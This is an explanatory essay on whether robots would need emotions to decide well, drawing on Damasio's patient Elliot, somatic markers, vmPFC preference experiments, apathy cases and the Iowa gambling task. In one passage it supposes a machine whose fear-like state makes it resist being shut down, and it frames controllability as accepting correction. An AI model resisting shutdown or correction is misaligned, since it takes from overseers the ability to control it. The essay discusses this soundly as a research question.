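# Would advanced robots need emotions to decide well, and could a mind without them be understood or controlled?

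## What is claimed, and what "emotion" means in it

Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers have argued for decades about whether an intelligent machine would need emotions. Many scientists think emotions are part of how people and other animals think, and that an advanced robot without them would choose badly, misread the people around it, and be impossible to understand or control. They dispute the popular idea that a robot that calculates and feels nothing would be more rational than a person, though not the idea that it would be colder.

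That is really three propositions, and they do not stand or fall together:

1. Sound decisions need emotion.
2. Insight into people needs emotion.
3. People could neither understand nor control a mind that had no emotion.

The proposition about decisions has the most defenders. Edge's *Caring Machines*, a short essay on thinking machines, says, "Making a decision requires emotion." Its evidence is Elliot, a patient who kept his intelligence after brain damage but could no longer run his life. IAI's *A Puzzle About Emotional Robots* uses the example of buying bread. If a loaf costs £1 in one shop and £2 in another, arithmetic settles the matter. But suppose the cheaper shop underpays its staff and is up a steep hill, while the other is where your ex buys bread and is near a shoe shop, and you need trainers. There is always more to consider, so the essay argues that a robot outside a very simple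 environment would need emotion to cut the deliberation short. Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, reports that many people believe something like this about autonomous robots. He doubts that engineers could simply transfer human-like affect (the general word for states with a good or bad charge) to a machine, because in organisms it belongs to an evolved biological system.

Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Laboratory combined the propositions about decisions and about people in the preface to her 1997 book. MIT Technology Review's *Thinking About Emotional Machines* quotes her as writing that computers must recognise and express emotions, and also "have emotions", if they are to be "genuinely intelligent" and adapt to us. The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa, in an essay excerpted by MindBlog (2017), found both ideas in the robotics literature. Some researchers wanted emotion components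 to give a robot's decisions urgency, and others wanted them to help it understand human emotion. Pessoa thought a separate emotion module would not be enough and wanted emotion built into the whole design.

Fewer people argue for the proposition about understanding and control, and they tend to argue for only parts of it. Jean-Marc Fellous, in a contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), suggests that artificial emotions could make AI systems more ethical and let them genuinely "align" with humans. In *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study of its language model Claude (a program that learns from huge amounts of human writing to produce text), Anthropic calls anthropomorphic reasoning "essential" for understanding how such models behave. Anthropic does not claim that a mind without human-like machinery would be opaque to us, but that claim is the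 natural next step and is part of the proposition.

*Caring Machines* takes the opposite view, arguing that a machine that cannot feel will want nothing and therefore do nothing, so we have no reason to fear it. This points to a tension in the combined claim that an emotionless machine could not choose properly and that nobody could control it. To outmanoeuvre its owners, such a machine would have to decide rather well, at least by its own standards. Anyone who makes both claims needs to explain how a machine that cannot choose properly would become impossible to control.

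### The words

When a person becomes afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body gets ready to move. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that these shifts are part of the emotion, not consequences of it. They give emotions two jobs: interpreting a situation in context, and reorganising how the creature processes everything else in response. An emotion in the functional sense is therefore a state that appraises a situation and changes attention, memory and action together, whether or not the creature feels anything. For example, fear makes a hiker who hears a rattle in the grass stop talking, scan the ground, lose interest in lunch and remember that bend in the path for years.

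A feeling is the conscious experience of an emotion, such as the dread you notice in a dentist's waiting room. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust explains the distinction by comparing emotion to memory. People have an experience when they remember something, but a laptop's "memory" only stores information and retrieves it later. "Emotion" has the same two senses. Biologists who study other species need this distinction, so *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* reserves "feelings" for conscious experience and uses "affective states" for conditions that an animal may or may not consciously experience.

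Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, says that emotions, as functional states, evolved to control behaviour at a level between reflexes and deliberate, goal-directed behaviour. Reflexes are fast but narrow and rigid, while deliberate behaviour is flexible but slow. Many different signs of danger feed into one central state, which drives many different responses, so a mouse may freeze or bolt depending on how close the threat is. Unlike most reflexes, the state also comes in degrees and outlasts the stimulus. Adolphs excludes hunger and thirst because they are not about anything in the surroundings, and doubts that the brain's reward system counts as an emotion. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, used a broader definition in an interview with Edge. He described both fear and hunger as ways of thinking that give certain goals top priority, while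 other systems may suppress long-range planning.

*The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* sets out two dimensions that psychologists commonly use to describe affective states. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. An unexpected refund feels pleasant, and a parking fine feels unpleasant. Arousal is how activated or deactivated a person feels. A warm bath and a last-minute winning goal may be equally pleasant, but the goal causes more arousal.

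Two more terms come from machine learning. Reward is the number that training pushes a learning machine to increase. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, might get one point for each square metre of clean floor. A value function is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. The vacuum's estimate would be high in the middle of a dirty hallway with a full battery, and low when it was stuck under the bed with four per cent battery, even though it had not yet gained or lost any points in either place. This estimate resembles a good or bad feeling about one's prospects, a similarity that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, emphasized in 2025.

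Not everyone accepts that an emotion can be unfelt. In *The Challenge of “Defining” Emotions*, Ortony (2025) argues that an emotion must be about something, matter to the person, be positive or negative, be conscious, and be hard to switch off at will. He thinks an unconscious emotion makes no more sense than an unfelt pain. If his definition is right, a machine without consciousness has no emotions, whatever researchers discover about its inner workings. But Ortony says he is proposing where to draw a line, not reporting a fact about nature. The functional definition leaves his question about consciousness open and lets researchers study questions they can check from outside. Goldenberg and Gross also don't treat a lack of conscious feeling as ruling out emotion.

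### Three things a decision-maker might need

Much of the dispute arises because people shift between three readings of "need emotions". On the weak reading, a decision-maker needs something that ranks outcomes as better or worse. On the middle reading, it needs functional emotions, such as a fear-like state that reorders its priorities. On the strong reading, it needs emotions that are felt or are close to human ones.

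A thermostat, a chess program and a dog that has just heard fireworks all satisfy the weak reading, because each ranks some outcomes above others. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the boiler on at 18, so in a minimal sense it ranks 20 above 18. The chess program scores every position it examines, and the dog ranks being under the bed above being in the garden. Anything that makes decisions must satisfy the weak reading, because a system that ranked no outcome above any other would have no basis for choosing and so would not be deciding. The weak reading is therefore true by definition. No evidence from brain-damaged patients or robots could refute it, and it gives an engineer no reason to install anything that a thermostat lacks.

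On the middle reading, the three differ. When the chess program's queen comes under attack, a score drops and the search goes on much as before. When the rockets start, the dog abandons its dinner, ignores its name, swivels its ears to the window, bolts, and balks at the garden door the next evening. It is a question of fact whether a machine with the dog's kind of problem (several needs, little time, trouble from unexpected directions) must contain a state that makes all these changes together. The chess program plays superbly without one, but chess is far more orderly than the dog's world. The distinction is also slightly blurred, because some chess engines budget extra thinking time when their score falls, which is a small part of what the dog's state does.

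On the strong reading, a machine would need still more. Perhaps fear helps the dog only because the dog feels it, and a machine would have to feel its emotions too. Or perhaps a machine would need roughly the same set of emotions as humans, including fear, shame and affection. These are also questions of fact, though the one about feeling is very hard to test.

Separating these three readings makes it easier to see where an argument switches between them. *Caring Machines* begins from the point that deciding requires wanting one outcome more than another, which is the weak reading. It then calls wanting "fundamentally emotional", describes it as a visceral pang, and concludes that machines cannot decide unless they feel. Ortony would reject the second step, because in his account wants are not emotions. A want is in itself neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and a person can want to take the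 subway to work without any pang. *Spock's Dirty Little Secret*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar move with more care. It argues that even Star Trek's logical Mr Spock must have some notion of which ideas are useful, and that "for humans at least" only emotion can supply one. That qualification limits the claim to humans, so the argument does not show that robots need emotions.

A broad definition of emotion can also make the claim that decisions need emotion trivially true. *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry*, a paper on depression, defines an agent's emotional state as a pair, E = (Model, Valence), where the model is the agent's picture of the world and valence is the number its objective function assigns to that picture. This definition may work well for depression, but taken literally, it means that a chess program is in an emotional state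 on every move.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) give a current statement of the middle reading in *From cacophony to hierarchy*. They argue that any system that must act flexibly across unpredictable situations needs a quick way to judge how things stand, gauge urgency and change its approach. Emotions do this in animals, so emotion-like states may be a "convergent solution" that capable machines arrive at too. They offer this as a possibility and acknowledge the main difficulty, that a language model learns from human writing, so any emotion-like states inside it may be copies of what people wrote. To support the middle reading, the states would have to regulate the machine in the way its problems require, and not just in the way its training text would predict.

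*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) defends the strong reading outright. It argues that a creature cannot attend to all its needs at once, so affect must prioritize some over others, and that a system that works this way must register its good and bad states subjectively. The first claim is hard to dispute, so the controversy is over the second. The scheduler in a laptop also ranks competing demands and serves the most pressing, and few people would conclude that the laptop feels anything. The agent in the paper does more than a scheduler, since it weighs its own needs against opportunities it expects to meet, but it is not obvious why this added ability should involve experience.

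### From Spock to emotional computers

Spock is the usual example of a purely logical mind. In a later paper with the same main title as her book *Affective Computing*, Picard jokes that many people regard him as the patron saint of computer science. She also points out that they misremember Spock, who had emotions but was very good at hiding them.

Some AI researchers doubted the stereotype early on. Herbert Simon argued in 1967 that a mind with many goals needs a way to interrupt itself. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky opened his section on *Emotion* by asking why people find emotion harder to explain than intellect. His example is someone who stays awake at a task by picturing an infuriating rival. He wrote that using anger this way is no less rational than using a stick to reach something. In a remark that people still repeat, he said the question was not whether intelligent machines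 could have emotions but "whether machines can be intelligent without any emotions".

Minsky's argument around that line is more specific. Any goal that lasts long enough will conflict with other goals, so a long project needs some defence against competing interests, and that defence is likely to produce what we call emotional reactions. Minsky suspected that machines able to change their own abilities would need elaborate checks and balances for the same reason. He also noted that "machinelike" has two opposite meanings, completely indifferent and relentlessly devoted to a single cause, and that both suggest some stupidity. All this belongs to the middle reading, and he offered it as a suspicion.

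Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), who later became known for his warnings about AI, attacked "the stereotype of the emotionless AI" in *Emotions*, a mailing-list post. He predicted: "We'll have human-equivalent computational emotions long before we have human-equivalent reasoning." He argued that emotion must be the older and simpler mechanism, because dogs have emotions but only humans have sophisticated general reasoning. He thought the computers of the day were utterly unintelligent, and ranked the chess machine Deep Thought below an insect. But he wrote that nobody had yet built an emotional computer only because nobody saw a profit in it.

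He also had a theory about where the stereotype came from. To imagine being Deep Thought, a person has to suppress their emotions, since the machine has none. They should also suppress their memory, language and sense of space, but nobody can imagine doing that, so the lack of emotions comes to seem like the essence of being a machine.

Yudkowsky's post predicts the order in which kinds of AI would arrive, so it does not quite support the claim that intelligence requires emotion, though people sometimes cite it for that. He was unsure whether engineers could separate emotion from reasoning, and he expected emotional AIs to be followed by minds "who may or may not have anything recognizable as emotions". He also expected science to solve the problem of emotion completely before machines reasoned as well as people. That prediction has held up poorly, since Ortony wrote in 2025 that emotion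 theorists still do not agree on what emotions are.

### What would count as evidence

Since nothing could tell against the weak reading, evidence matters only for the other two.

The middle reading of the claim about decisions gains support if people who lose their emotions but keep their intellect choose badly, provided the lost emotion explains the bad choices better than any other effect of the injury. It gains more support if machines without emotion-like states stall or blunder in open-ended work and recover once engineers add them, or if such states appear in machines that never learned from human text. A machine that ran a long, messy project well using only a value function and a planner, with no state that shifted attention, memory and action together, would be strong evidence against it. Evidence from patients cannot settle the question alone. Picard records the standard objection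 that airplanes fly without flapping their wings. The findings about people that she cites in reply show how human brains make decisions, but they don't show that every mind must make them that way.

The felt version is harder to test. Two machines might behave identically while only one felt anything, so the case has to rely on a theory of consciousness, and those theories differ widely. In illustrative assessments of today's language models, Chandaria and colleagues got probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions they used.

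People with blunted emotions who misjudge others, even when they have the facts and want to get it right, would be good evidence that insight into people requires emotion. A person or machine that reads others accurately, over time and in unfamiliar situations, without being moved by them would be evidence against it. Language models are harder to interpret because they may have picked up emotion-like states while learning about people from their writing. A model's accuracy would therefore not show that emotion is unnecessary unless an examination of its internal workings found no such states.

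The proposition about understanding and control has to be limited to minds of broad ability, since people understand thermostats well enough and can switch off a chess program. Understanding can be tested by comparing how well observers predict two equally capable machines, one with emotion-like states and one without. Control can be tested by whether people can correct, redirect or shut down each machine without resistance from it. A broadly capable, emotionless machine that people could predict and that accepted correction would refute the proposition. A machine whose fear-like state made it resist being shut down would not refute it, because the proposition concerns minds without emotion, but would undermine the practical conclusion people usually draw, which is that emotions should be built in.

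## People who lost part of their emotional life, and how they decide

Tumours, strokes and accidents sometimes damage the brain in ways that reduce a person's emotions but leave the intellect largely intact. These injuries are the nearest thing to an experiment on whether sound decisions need emotion. Most of the debate concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. People with vmPFC damage often wreck their lives with bad choices while scoring well on intelligence tests.

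### Elliot

The famous case is Elliot, a man in his thirties who appears in the neurologist Antonio Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994). Research papers call him patient EVR, and Paul Eslinger and Damasio published an early report on him in 1985. According to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, he had been a happily married father of two and a leader in his community. Then he developed severe headaches and trouble concentrating, and other people had to finish his work. Doctors found a meningioma, a usually benign tumour of the membranes around the brain. It had grown to the size of a small orange and was pushing both frontal lobes upward. Surgeons removed it and the frontal tissue it had damaged.

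Elliot recovered physically, but he could no longer organize his working day. He needed prompting to get up and go to the office. If he had a client's documents to sort, he might stop to read one of them, carefully and intelligently, until it was time to go home. Or he might spend the afternoon wondering whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. His employer dismissed him, and so did later employers. He collected junk. He tried one business after another, went into partnership with a disreputable man against his friends' warnings, and lost all his savings. His wife divorced him. His second marriage, to a woman his family and friends disapproved of, was brief and also ended in divorce. When Damasio met him, he was living in the care of a sibling, and the authorities had refused him disability benefits because several professionals had found nothing wrong with his mind.

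Elliot's test results help explain why they thought so. His IQ was in the superior range, and his language, perception and arithmetic were intact. He scored 100 and 95 per cent on two memory tests that used counting or sums as a distraction. Many patients with frontal lobe damage do badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which the examiner changes the sorting rule and the patient has to notice and switch, but Elliot did it easily. He could also make sensible estimates from scraps of knowledge, such as how many giraffes live in New York City.

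Damasio admits that he was slow to look at Elliot's emotions, because at first nothing seemed wrong. Elliot was pleasant, controlled and quietly funny. But over many hours of conversation he described the collapse of his life without any sadness or impatience, and Damasio was more upset by the story than Elliot was. After a colleague showed Elliot pictures of burning houses and people about to drown, he said that subjects that once stirred strong feelings in him, good or bad, no longer did.

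Perhaps he had simply forgotten how social life works. Another colleague, Jeffrey Saver, checked this with five tasks, in work that he and Damasio published in 1991. He asked Elliot:

- what a man who has broken his wife's flower pot could do to stop her getting angry
- what might happen after a bank teller hands someone too much money
- how a newcomer to a neighbourhood might have come to make good friends there
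- which of three cartoon panels showed the likeliest outcome of a scene
- whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and why

Elliot did as well as healthy people on the flower pot and cartoon tests, and better at thinking of consequences. His moral reasoning was more mature than that of most adults. But after coming up with plenty of workable options in one session, he smiled and said, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

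Damasio's explanation is that nearly all the tasks required Elliot to list or predict things rather than choose, and that in real life each choice provokes a response, which calls for another choice. This is plausible but slightly too simple, because the question about the stolen drug did require a choice, and Elliot made one and defended it well. He had also given sensible answers when Eslinger asked whether he would steal if he needed cash and nobody would find out, and whether he would buy or sell a company's shares. So he could choose well in hypothetical cases but failed to do so in his own life.

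Damasio came to suspect that without emotion Elliot could not give different options different values, which left his "decision-making landscape hopelessly flat". He reported the same combination of poor decisions and flat emotion in all twelve patients his group had studied with similar damage. This is a correlation, however, and the injury took away more than emotion. In Elliot's case the tumour had also destroyed the white matter (the brain's wiring) at the core of the right frontal lobe. Damasio himself raised the possibility of a subtle fault in working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), reviewing research on patients with vmPFC damage, list problems with value-based choice, imagining the future and what might have been, bodily arousal, recognising emotions, empathy, moral judgement and false memories. Difficulty imagining the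 future could itself lead to ruinous financial decisions, whatever the person's emotions.

### Two dates and an icy road

People often tell another of Damasio's stories, which may be even better known, about Elliot, though the book does not name the patient. (Ilya Sutskever retold a similar case in 2025.) A man with vmPFC damage drove to the laboratory one winter day after freezing rain. On the way he saw a woman ahead skid on a patch of ice, panic, brake and slide into a ditch. He drove over the same patch, calmly following the correct procedure for ice, and later described all this as if nothing much had happened.

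The next day Damasio offered him two dates for his next visit, a few days apart. The man took out his appointment book and spent most of half an hour going through the reasons for and against each date, including his other engagements and the likely weather. When the researchers finally told him to come on the second date, he said "That's fine" and put the book away.

Damasio thinks most people would have felt that the exercise was becoming ridiculous, pictured the others getting bored, and tossed a coin. That seems right, but this was one half-hour in one man's life, and because the researchers interrupted him, nobody knows whether he would have settled on a date by himself. The dates may also have been equally good, and a healthy person might not have had a preference either. He seems to have lacked any sense that the question did not deserve half an hour. The same condition may have helped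 him on the ice, where a normal jolt of fear might have put him in the ditch too.

### Somatic markers

Damasio based his somatic (from *soma*, Greek for body) marker hypothesis on these patients. A somatic marker is a bodily signal, learned from past outcomes, that marks an option as good or bad before the person has finished deliberating. Suppose a woman gets several quotes for a new kitchen and picks a builder who charges half what the others do.

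1. The outcome is bad. The builder disappears with her £4,000 deposit.
2. Her body reacts. Her stomach drops and her heart pounds.
3. Her brain stores a link between that kind of offer and that bodily state. The vmPFC is well placed to do this, because it receives signals about the situation and about the body, and can trigger bodily changes itself. It stores a way to recreate the state, not the state itself.
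4. Two years later she needs a new roof, and one quote is half the price of the rest. The thought of accepting it reactivates the link, and her stomach tightens before she has compared anything.
5. The signal biases her choice. She may drop the cheap quote at once, or look at it much harder than she would have done. Then she reasons about whatever is left.

Markers can also be positive. Damasio thinks that a good feeling about a distant result gets people through surgery, jogging and medical school. Positive or negative, a marker shortens the list of options and helps keep attention and working memory on the ones that matter, but it does not make the decision. He argues that the third and fourth steps fail in people with vmPFC damage, so these patients have to reason through options that other people would never have considered.

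Damasio proposes a second route that bypasses the body, the "as if" loop, in which the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala (a cluster of cells involved in fear and other emotions) act directly on the brain areas that sense the body. Those areas then show roughly the same pattern of activity as if the stomach had really tightened. He thinks people learn this shortcut as they grow up, after years of real bodily reactions. Anyone who argues from his theory that a robot needs a pounding heart has to account for this loop, because adults can apparently sometimes decide without that bodily reaction.

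A marker also doesn't have to be felt. Damasio says that markers can work outside awareness and that a good number of everyday decisions seem to involve no feeling. He describes bumblebees that learn, after as few as three visits, which colour of flower is likely to hold nectar, and he does not credit them with conscious choice. Yet he often writes as if feeling were essential, and in his introduction he suggests that good reasoning probably depends on a continued ability to experience feelings. An unfelt marker can still be an emotion in the functional sense, so the hypothesis supports the middle reading, at least for human beings, and supports the strong reading much less than its reputation suggests.

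Damasio's group later used a card game, the Iowa gambling task, to test it.

### The machine that stays in bed

In *Caring Machines*, her 2015 essay for Edge, the psychologist Abigail Marsh took Elliot's case further than Damasio did. She says no formula can settle ordinary choices, such as an apple or an orange, or pizza or a burrito, yet people find them easy because they feel that they want one more than the other. She traces this feeling to circuits deep in the brain, especially the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, which send signals forward to the vmPFC, the "final common pathway" for arriving at a decision. In her account, Elliot had lost this feeling of wanting, so he struggled to decide what to have for lunch, when to see a doctor and which colour of pen to use.

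She then compares him with severely depressed people who have anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure. They may spend days in bed because they do not expect to enjoy anything. She therefore expects that an unfeeling machine would remain "forever bedbound" and so be harmless.

Besides sliding from the weak reading to the strong one, Marsh makes claims about patients, and these are easier to check.

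After his injury, Elliot started businesses, built homes, managed investments, acquired junk and married again. He went bankrupt, and his family would have been much better off if he had done nothing. All this activity contradicts Marsh's claim that the injury left him unable to make decisions or take action.

Her account also implies that people with vmPFC damage should get stuck choosing between an apple and an orange. Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (2012) tested almost exactly that in *Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed, of value-based preference judgments*. They compared fifteen people with vmPFC damage, eight people with frontal damage elsewhere and 23 healthy people. They showed each person two things at a time on a screen and asked which they preferred. The pairs came from sets of twelve fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies,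 with 66 pairs in each set.

They were looking for breaches of transitivity. Someone who prefers pears to plums and plums to grapes should prefer pears to grapes, so choosing grapes over pears counts as an error. Fellows and Farah had found in 2007 that people with vmPFC damage made more of these errors than others when choosing between famous people, colours and foods. The larger experiment gave the same result, even without the three patients who had taken part in both studies. The vmPFC group did not do significantly worse than the others at judging which line was longer or which man looked older, so they were probably not just being careless.

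They were no slower than anyone else, though, and like everyone else, they took longer to choose between two things they liked about equally. They could still decide, and their choices weren't random. Over 330 choices in five categories, patients with damage on one side of the brain averaged about 24 errors and those with damage on both sides averaged 40, a difference that may be due to chance. Even the patients with damage on both sides agreed with their own overall rankings nearly nine times out of ten.

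This is a small study, and the difference between the vmPFC patients and the other frontal patients only just reached the usual statistical threshold. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues also mention that similar experiments on monkeys have had mixed results. Everyone in the study was told to choose as fast as they could without choosing at random. The man with the appointment book had no such instruction, and it might have helped him decide. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that vmPFC damage abolishes wanting and that people can't decide without wanting.

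These results fit better with a fault in ranking. Many neuroscientists think that activity in and around the vmPFC represents how much an option is worth, perhaps in a "common currency" that lets the brain compare things as different as pears and holidays. This resembles the numerical formula that Marsh says does not exist. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the region links each option to its value, and that damage makes the link unreliable. Choosing between two vegetables requires a steady ranking, but hardly a functional emotion. Marsh could reply that people rank options by a faint feeling of liking. If so, these patients still had enough of that feeling to rank most things consistently.

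Inconsistent choices between vegetables are also very different from going into business with a crook, and nobody has shown that inconsistent preferences explain what happened to Elliot.

### Indecision, bad decisions and inertia

Popular retellings tend to treat several different problems as one. Spending half an hour choosing between two dates is indecision, and doing nothing at all is inertia. Investing your savings with a man your friends have warned you about is a bad decision, but Elliot does not seem to have agonised over it. A person can have one of these problems without the others, and some affect behaviour in opposite ways. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues point out that the 1985 report on Elliot described paralysing indecision, while other researchers have linked the same kind of damage to impulsiveness.

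People with auto-activation deficit illustrate inertia better than most vmPFC patients do. They do almost nothing unprompted but can act and reason when someone asks them to. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* classes the condition as the most severe form of apathy. It usually follows damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, structures deep under the cortex that help to start and select actions. Causes include carbon monoxide poisoning and, in one case, a wasp sting. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues described eight patients who had lost their drive but kept their intellect, some of whom also had elaborate compulsions.

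The parents of one patient, a 19-year-old woman, left her on a bench in a village square in Corsica for a short rest and found her in the same place after sunset. Another time, she got badly sunburnt on a beach because she stayed still as her umbrella's shadow moved off her. Another patient, a retired police officer, never asked for food, even after more than a day without any, and ate dishes he used to dislike as contentedly as his old favourites. When doctors asked such patients what they had been thinking about during hours of silence, they answered that they had been thinking about nothing. They did not report being sad or bored.

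One of them was a 60-year-old professor who used to start work at three in the morning. After several tiny strokes, he could sit opposite his doctor indefinitely, waiting for the first question, which he then answered briefly and well. He stayed like this for at least seven years. His intelligence and memory were excellent, but he failed badly at the card sorting test that Elliot had found easy, so the two men's problems differed even in their test results.

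These patients are much closer to Marsh's bedbound machine than Elliot was. They support her view up to a point, because they also seem emotionally flat, and some neurologists think the emotional loss comes first and causes the rest. But the professor still did some of his teaching and went to board meetings. He said he did things because he ought to, with no liking or enthusiasm. So he could act a little without anything that sounds like a pang of wanting.

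*Disconnecting force from money* proposes that the fault lies in the step that turns an expected reward into action. If so, a patient might squeeze a handle hard when told to, and understand that a harder squeeze would earn more money, but still not squeeze harder to earn it. Knowing that one outcome is better would then be separate from being moved to get it. An engineer would have to build both into a robot, but the robot does not obviously need a feeling to connect them. It could follow a rule to start the highest-ranked task whenever it is idle.

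The comparison supports Marsh even less when prompting is taken into account. Prompting often, though not always, gets these patients to act, and they then act competently. A machine in the same condition would sit still until someone gave it an instruction and would then carry it out, so whether people had reason to fear it would depend on the instruction.

Patients do not fit neatly into categories. Elliot launched many ventures but needed prompting in the morning. Damasio also describes a New York stockbroker, known as patient A, who lost much of both frontal lobes to a tumour and surgery in the 1930s. He sat at home planning his return to work and never carried out even the simplest of his plans. A theory that explains the appointment book does not automatically explain the bankruptcy or the bench in Corsica, and "he lost his emotions and could not decide" is too loose to explain any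 of them.

### From damaged brains to designed minds

People with vmPFC damage still have emotions. Many are irritable. Elliot occasionally flared up in anger but calmed down moments later. Patient A was boastful and cruel about other people, and became abusive when frustrated. A third patient in Damasio's book, with frontal lobe damage from around the time of birth, was usually docile but could lose his temper over any change of routine. In the preference experiment, the vmPFC group averaged 13 on a standard depression questionnaire, compared with 4 for the healthy group. The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers had excluded healthy volunteers with high scores, but people with no emotions would presumably not report much low mood.

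So these patients still have emotions, but distorted ones. They may feel too little about next year and too much about a small frustration this afternoon. That could make them choose worse than someone with no emotions at all, because unreliable guidance can be worse than none. Their mistakes are therefore poor evidence of what an emotionless mind would do.

Airplanes fly without flapping their wings, and robots might likewise decide well without emotions, even if a person whose injury removed every emotion and nothing else could not. The human brain developed with emotion, both in evolution and in each person's childhood, and its other parts depend on emotional signals. When a tumour cuts those signals off, the rest of the brain lacks an input it needs. A machine built without emotions would not have this gap, because its designers would have had to find another way to set its goals and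 stop it dithering for it to work at all.

Damasio's own account of how somatic markers evolved strengthens this worry. He says evolution tends to reuse what works and rarely builds anything entirely new. Animals had body-based ways of choosing long before they could reason, and he thinks it would have been efficient for reasoning to stay connected to them. If that is right, human reason may depend on the body partly because of how it evolved, and a robot designed from scratch would not inherit that connection.

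His case against pure reasoning also depends on human weaknesses. He gives the example of using cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to meet a valuable client who is your best friend's worst enemy. You would have to estimate the gains and losses at many points in the future, convert money and friendship into the same units, and keep all the intermediate results in your head. You would lose track, because "attention and working memory have a limited capacity." He admits that writing everything down would help, but it would take a lot of paper and more time than other people would give you. He adds that people are also bad at probability. These are reasons why a person cannot live by calculation alone. A computer may do far better at all of this, so they apply to a machine only so far as it has the same limits.

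The best evidence against the idea that the adults' trouble was only the shock of losing something they had learned to rely on comes from the patient whose injury dates from around birth. If a brain could easily find another way to make decisions, a child should have the best chance, since he hasn't yet come to depend on the missing part. But this patient never acquired normal social behaviour or managed to keep a job, and reward and punishment seemed to make little difference to him. The rest of his brain was still a human brain, though, built to work with frontal lobes. He was also missing far more than an emotional signal. When he was 19, surgeons found that his left frontal lobe was little more than a hollow and his right one was gone.

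Extra memory would not solve everything for a machine either. Damasio's point that real situations change in response to each choice applies to any decision-maker. If the client accepts the meeting, the friend may find out and the client may then want a discount, and each of these opens up more possibilities than the last. No computer could follow them all, so a machine would need some way to ignore most of them, as emotion seems to help people do.

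## The gambling experiments on feeling and foresight

Ordinary tests could not detect what was wrong with Elliot, so Damasio's group at the University of Iowa invented one that could. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task, that tests whether people learn to avoid choices that pay well now and lose later.

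A player gets $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards that look alike. The player tries to make as much profit as possible by taking one card at a time from any deck. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty, which the player discovers only after turning the card over. The game ends after 100 cards, though the player does not know this.

| Deck | Pay per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result over ten cards |
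|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Someone who drew only from A and B would lose about $2,500, more than the whole loan, while drawing only from C and D would win about $2,500.

Forty-four healthy adults played, along with Elliot, six people with similar brain damage and nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried every deck, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. Elliot started the same way but kept going back to A and B, as did the six patients with similar damage. The nine other patients did as well as the healthy group, although several had memory problems. Healthy players got better with practice, but Elliot never improved, even when he played again a month later, the next day, and a fourth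 time six months later.

The researchers had picked Elliot and the six similar patients because they had both vmPFC damage and a history of bad decisions. The game clearly detects people like Elliot, but we cannot infer from this experiment how often vmPFC damage leads to bad play.

Bechara and colleagues considered three explanations: the patients might be unusually hungry for rewards, indifferent to punishment, or unmoved by anything in the future. They then reversed the game so that the penalties came at once and the rewards came later. The patients now paid more attention to the immediate penalties than to the later rewards, which neither hunger for rewards nor indifference to punishment would explain. The researchers concluded that the patients had a "myopia" for the future. Perhaps thoughts about future outcomes faded from their working memory too quickly, or perhaps the thoughts lasted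 but nothing marked them as good or bad, as Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis would predict.

### Sweating before a bad choice

If the hypothesis is right, healthy players' bodies should react before they choose a bad deck, and Elliot's should not. The Iowa group looked for this reaction in the skin conductance response, a small change in sweating on the hand that indicates bodily arousal. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) compared seven patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy people. Both groups reacted after winning or losing money. The healthy players also began to react in the seconds before choosing, especially when they chose a bad deck, but the patients did not.

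The group's next study, *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997), was about timing. Ten healthy people and six patients with vmPFC damage played while the researchers measured sweating in the five seconds before each choice. After 20 cards, and then after every ten, the researchers stopped the game to ask what the player thought was going on and how they felt about it. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, give the average stages for healthy players:

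- Until about card 10, they had not yet met any penalties.
- From about card 10 to card 50, they had lost money but could not say which decks were risky. The researchers called this the pre-hunch period.
- From about card 50, they had a hunch that A and B were riskier.
- From about card 80, most of them could explain which decks were bad and why. This was the conceptual period.

In the pre-hunch period, healthy players began to sweat before bad choices and to prefer the good decks. Three of the ten never reached the conceptual period, when players could say which decks were bad and why, but they chose well anyway. Three of the six patients reached that period but never developed the anticipatory sweating and kept choosing the bad decks.

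The researchers concluded that unconscious signals guide healthy people before conscious knowledge does, and that without those signals knowledge may not be enough to choose well. The patients who knew better resemble Elliot, who could list his options and still not know what to do. But there were only three of them, and they were playing for pretend money, which someone with blunted emotions may not have cared about winning.

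### A learner with no body

A very simple computer program can also learn to avoid the bad decks. It keeps one number for each deck, its estimate of what a card from that deck is worth, and updates the number after every draw:

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is the pay minus any penalty. If the rate is 0.2, each card moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the latest outcome. Suppose all four estimates start at zero. The program draws once from each deck, then always draws from the deck with the highest estimate, taking the earlier letter in a tie. The order of the cards below is invented, but it fits the payoffs in the game.

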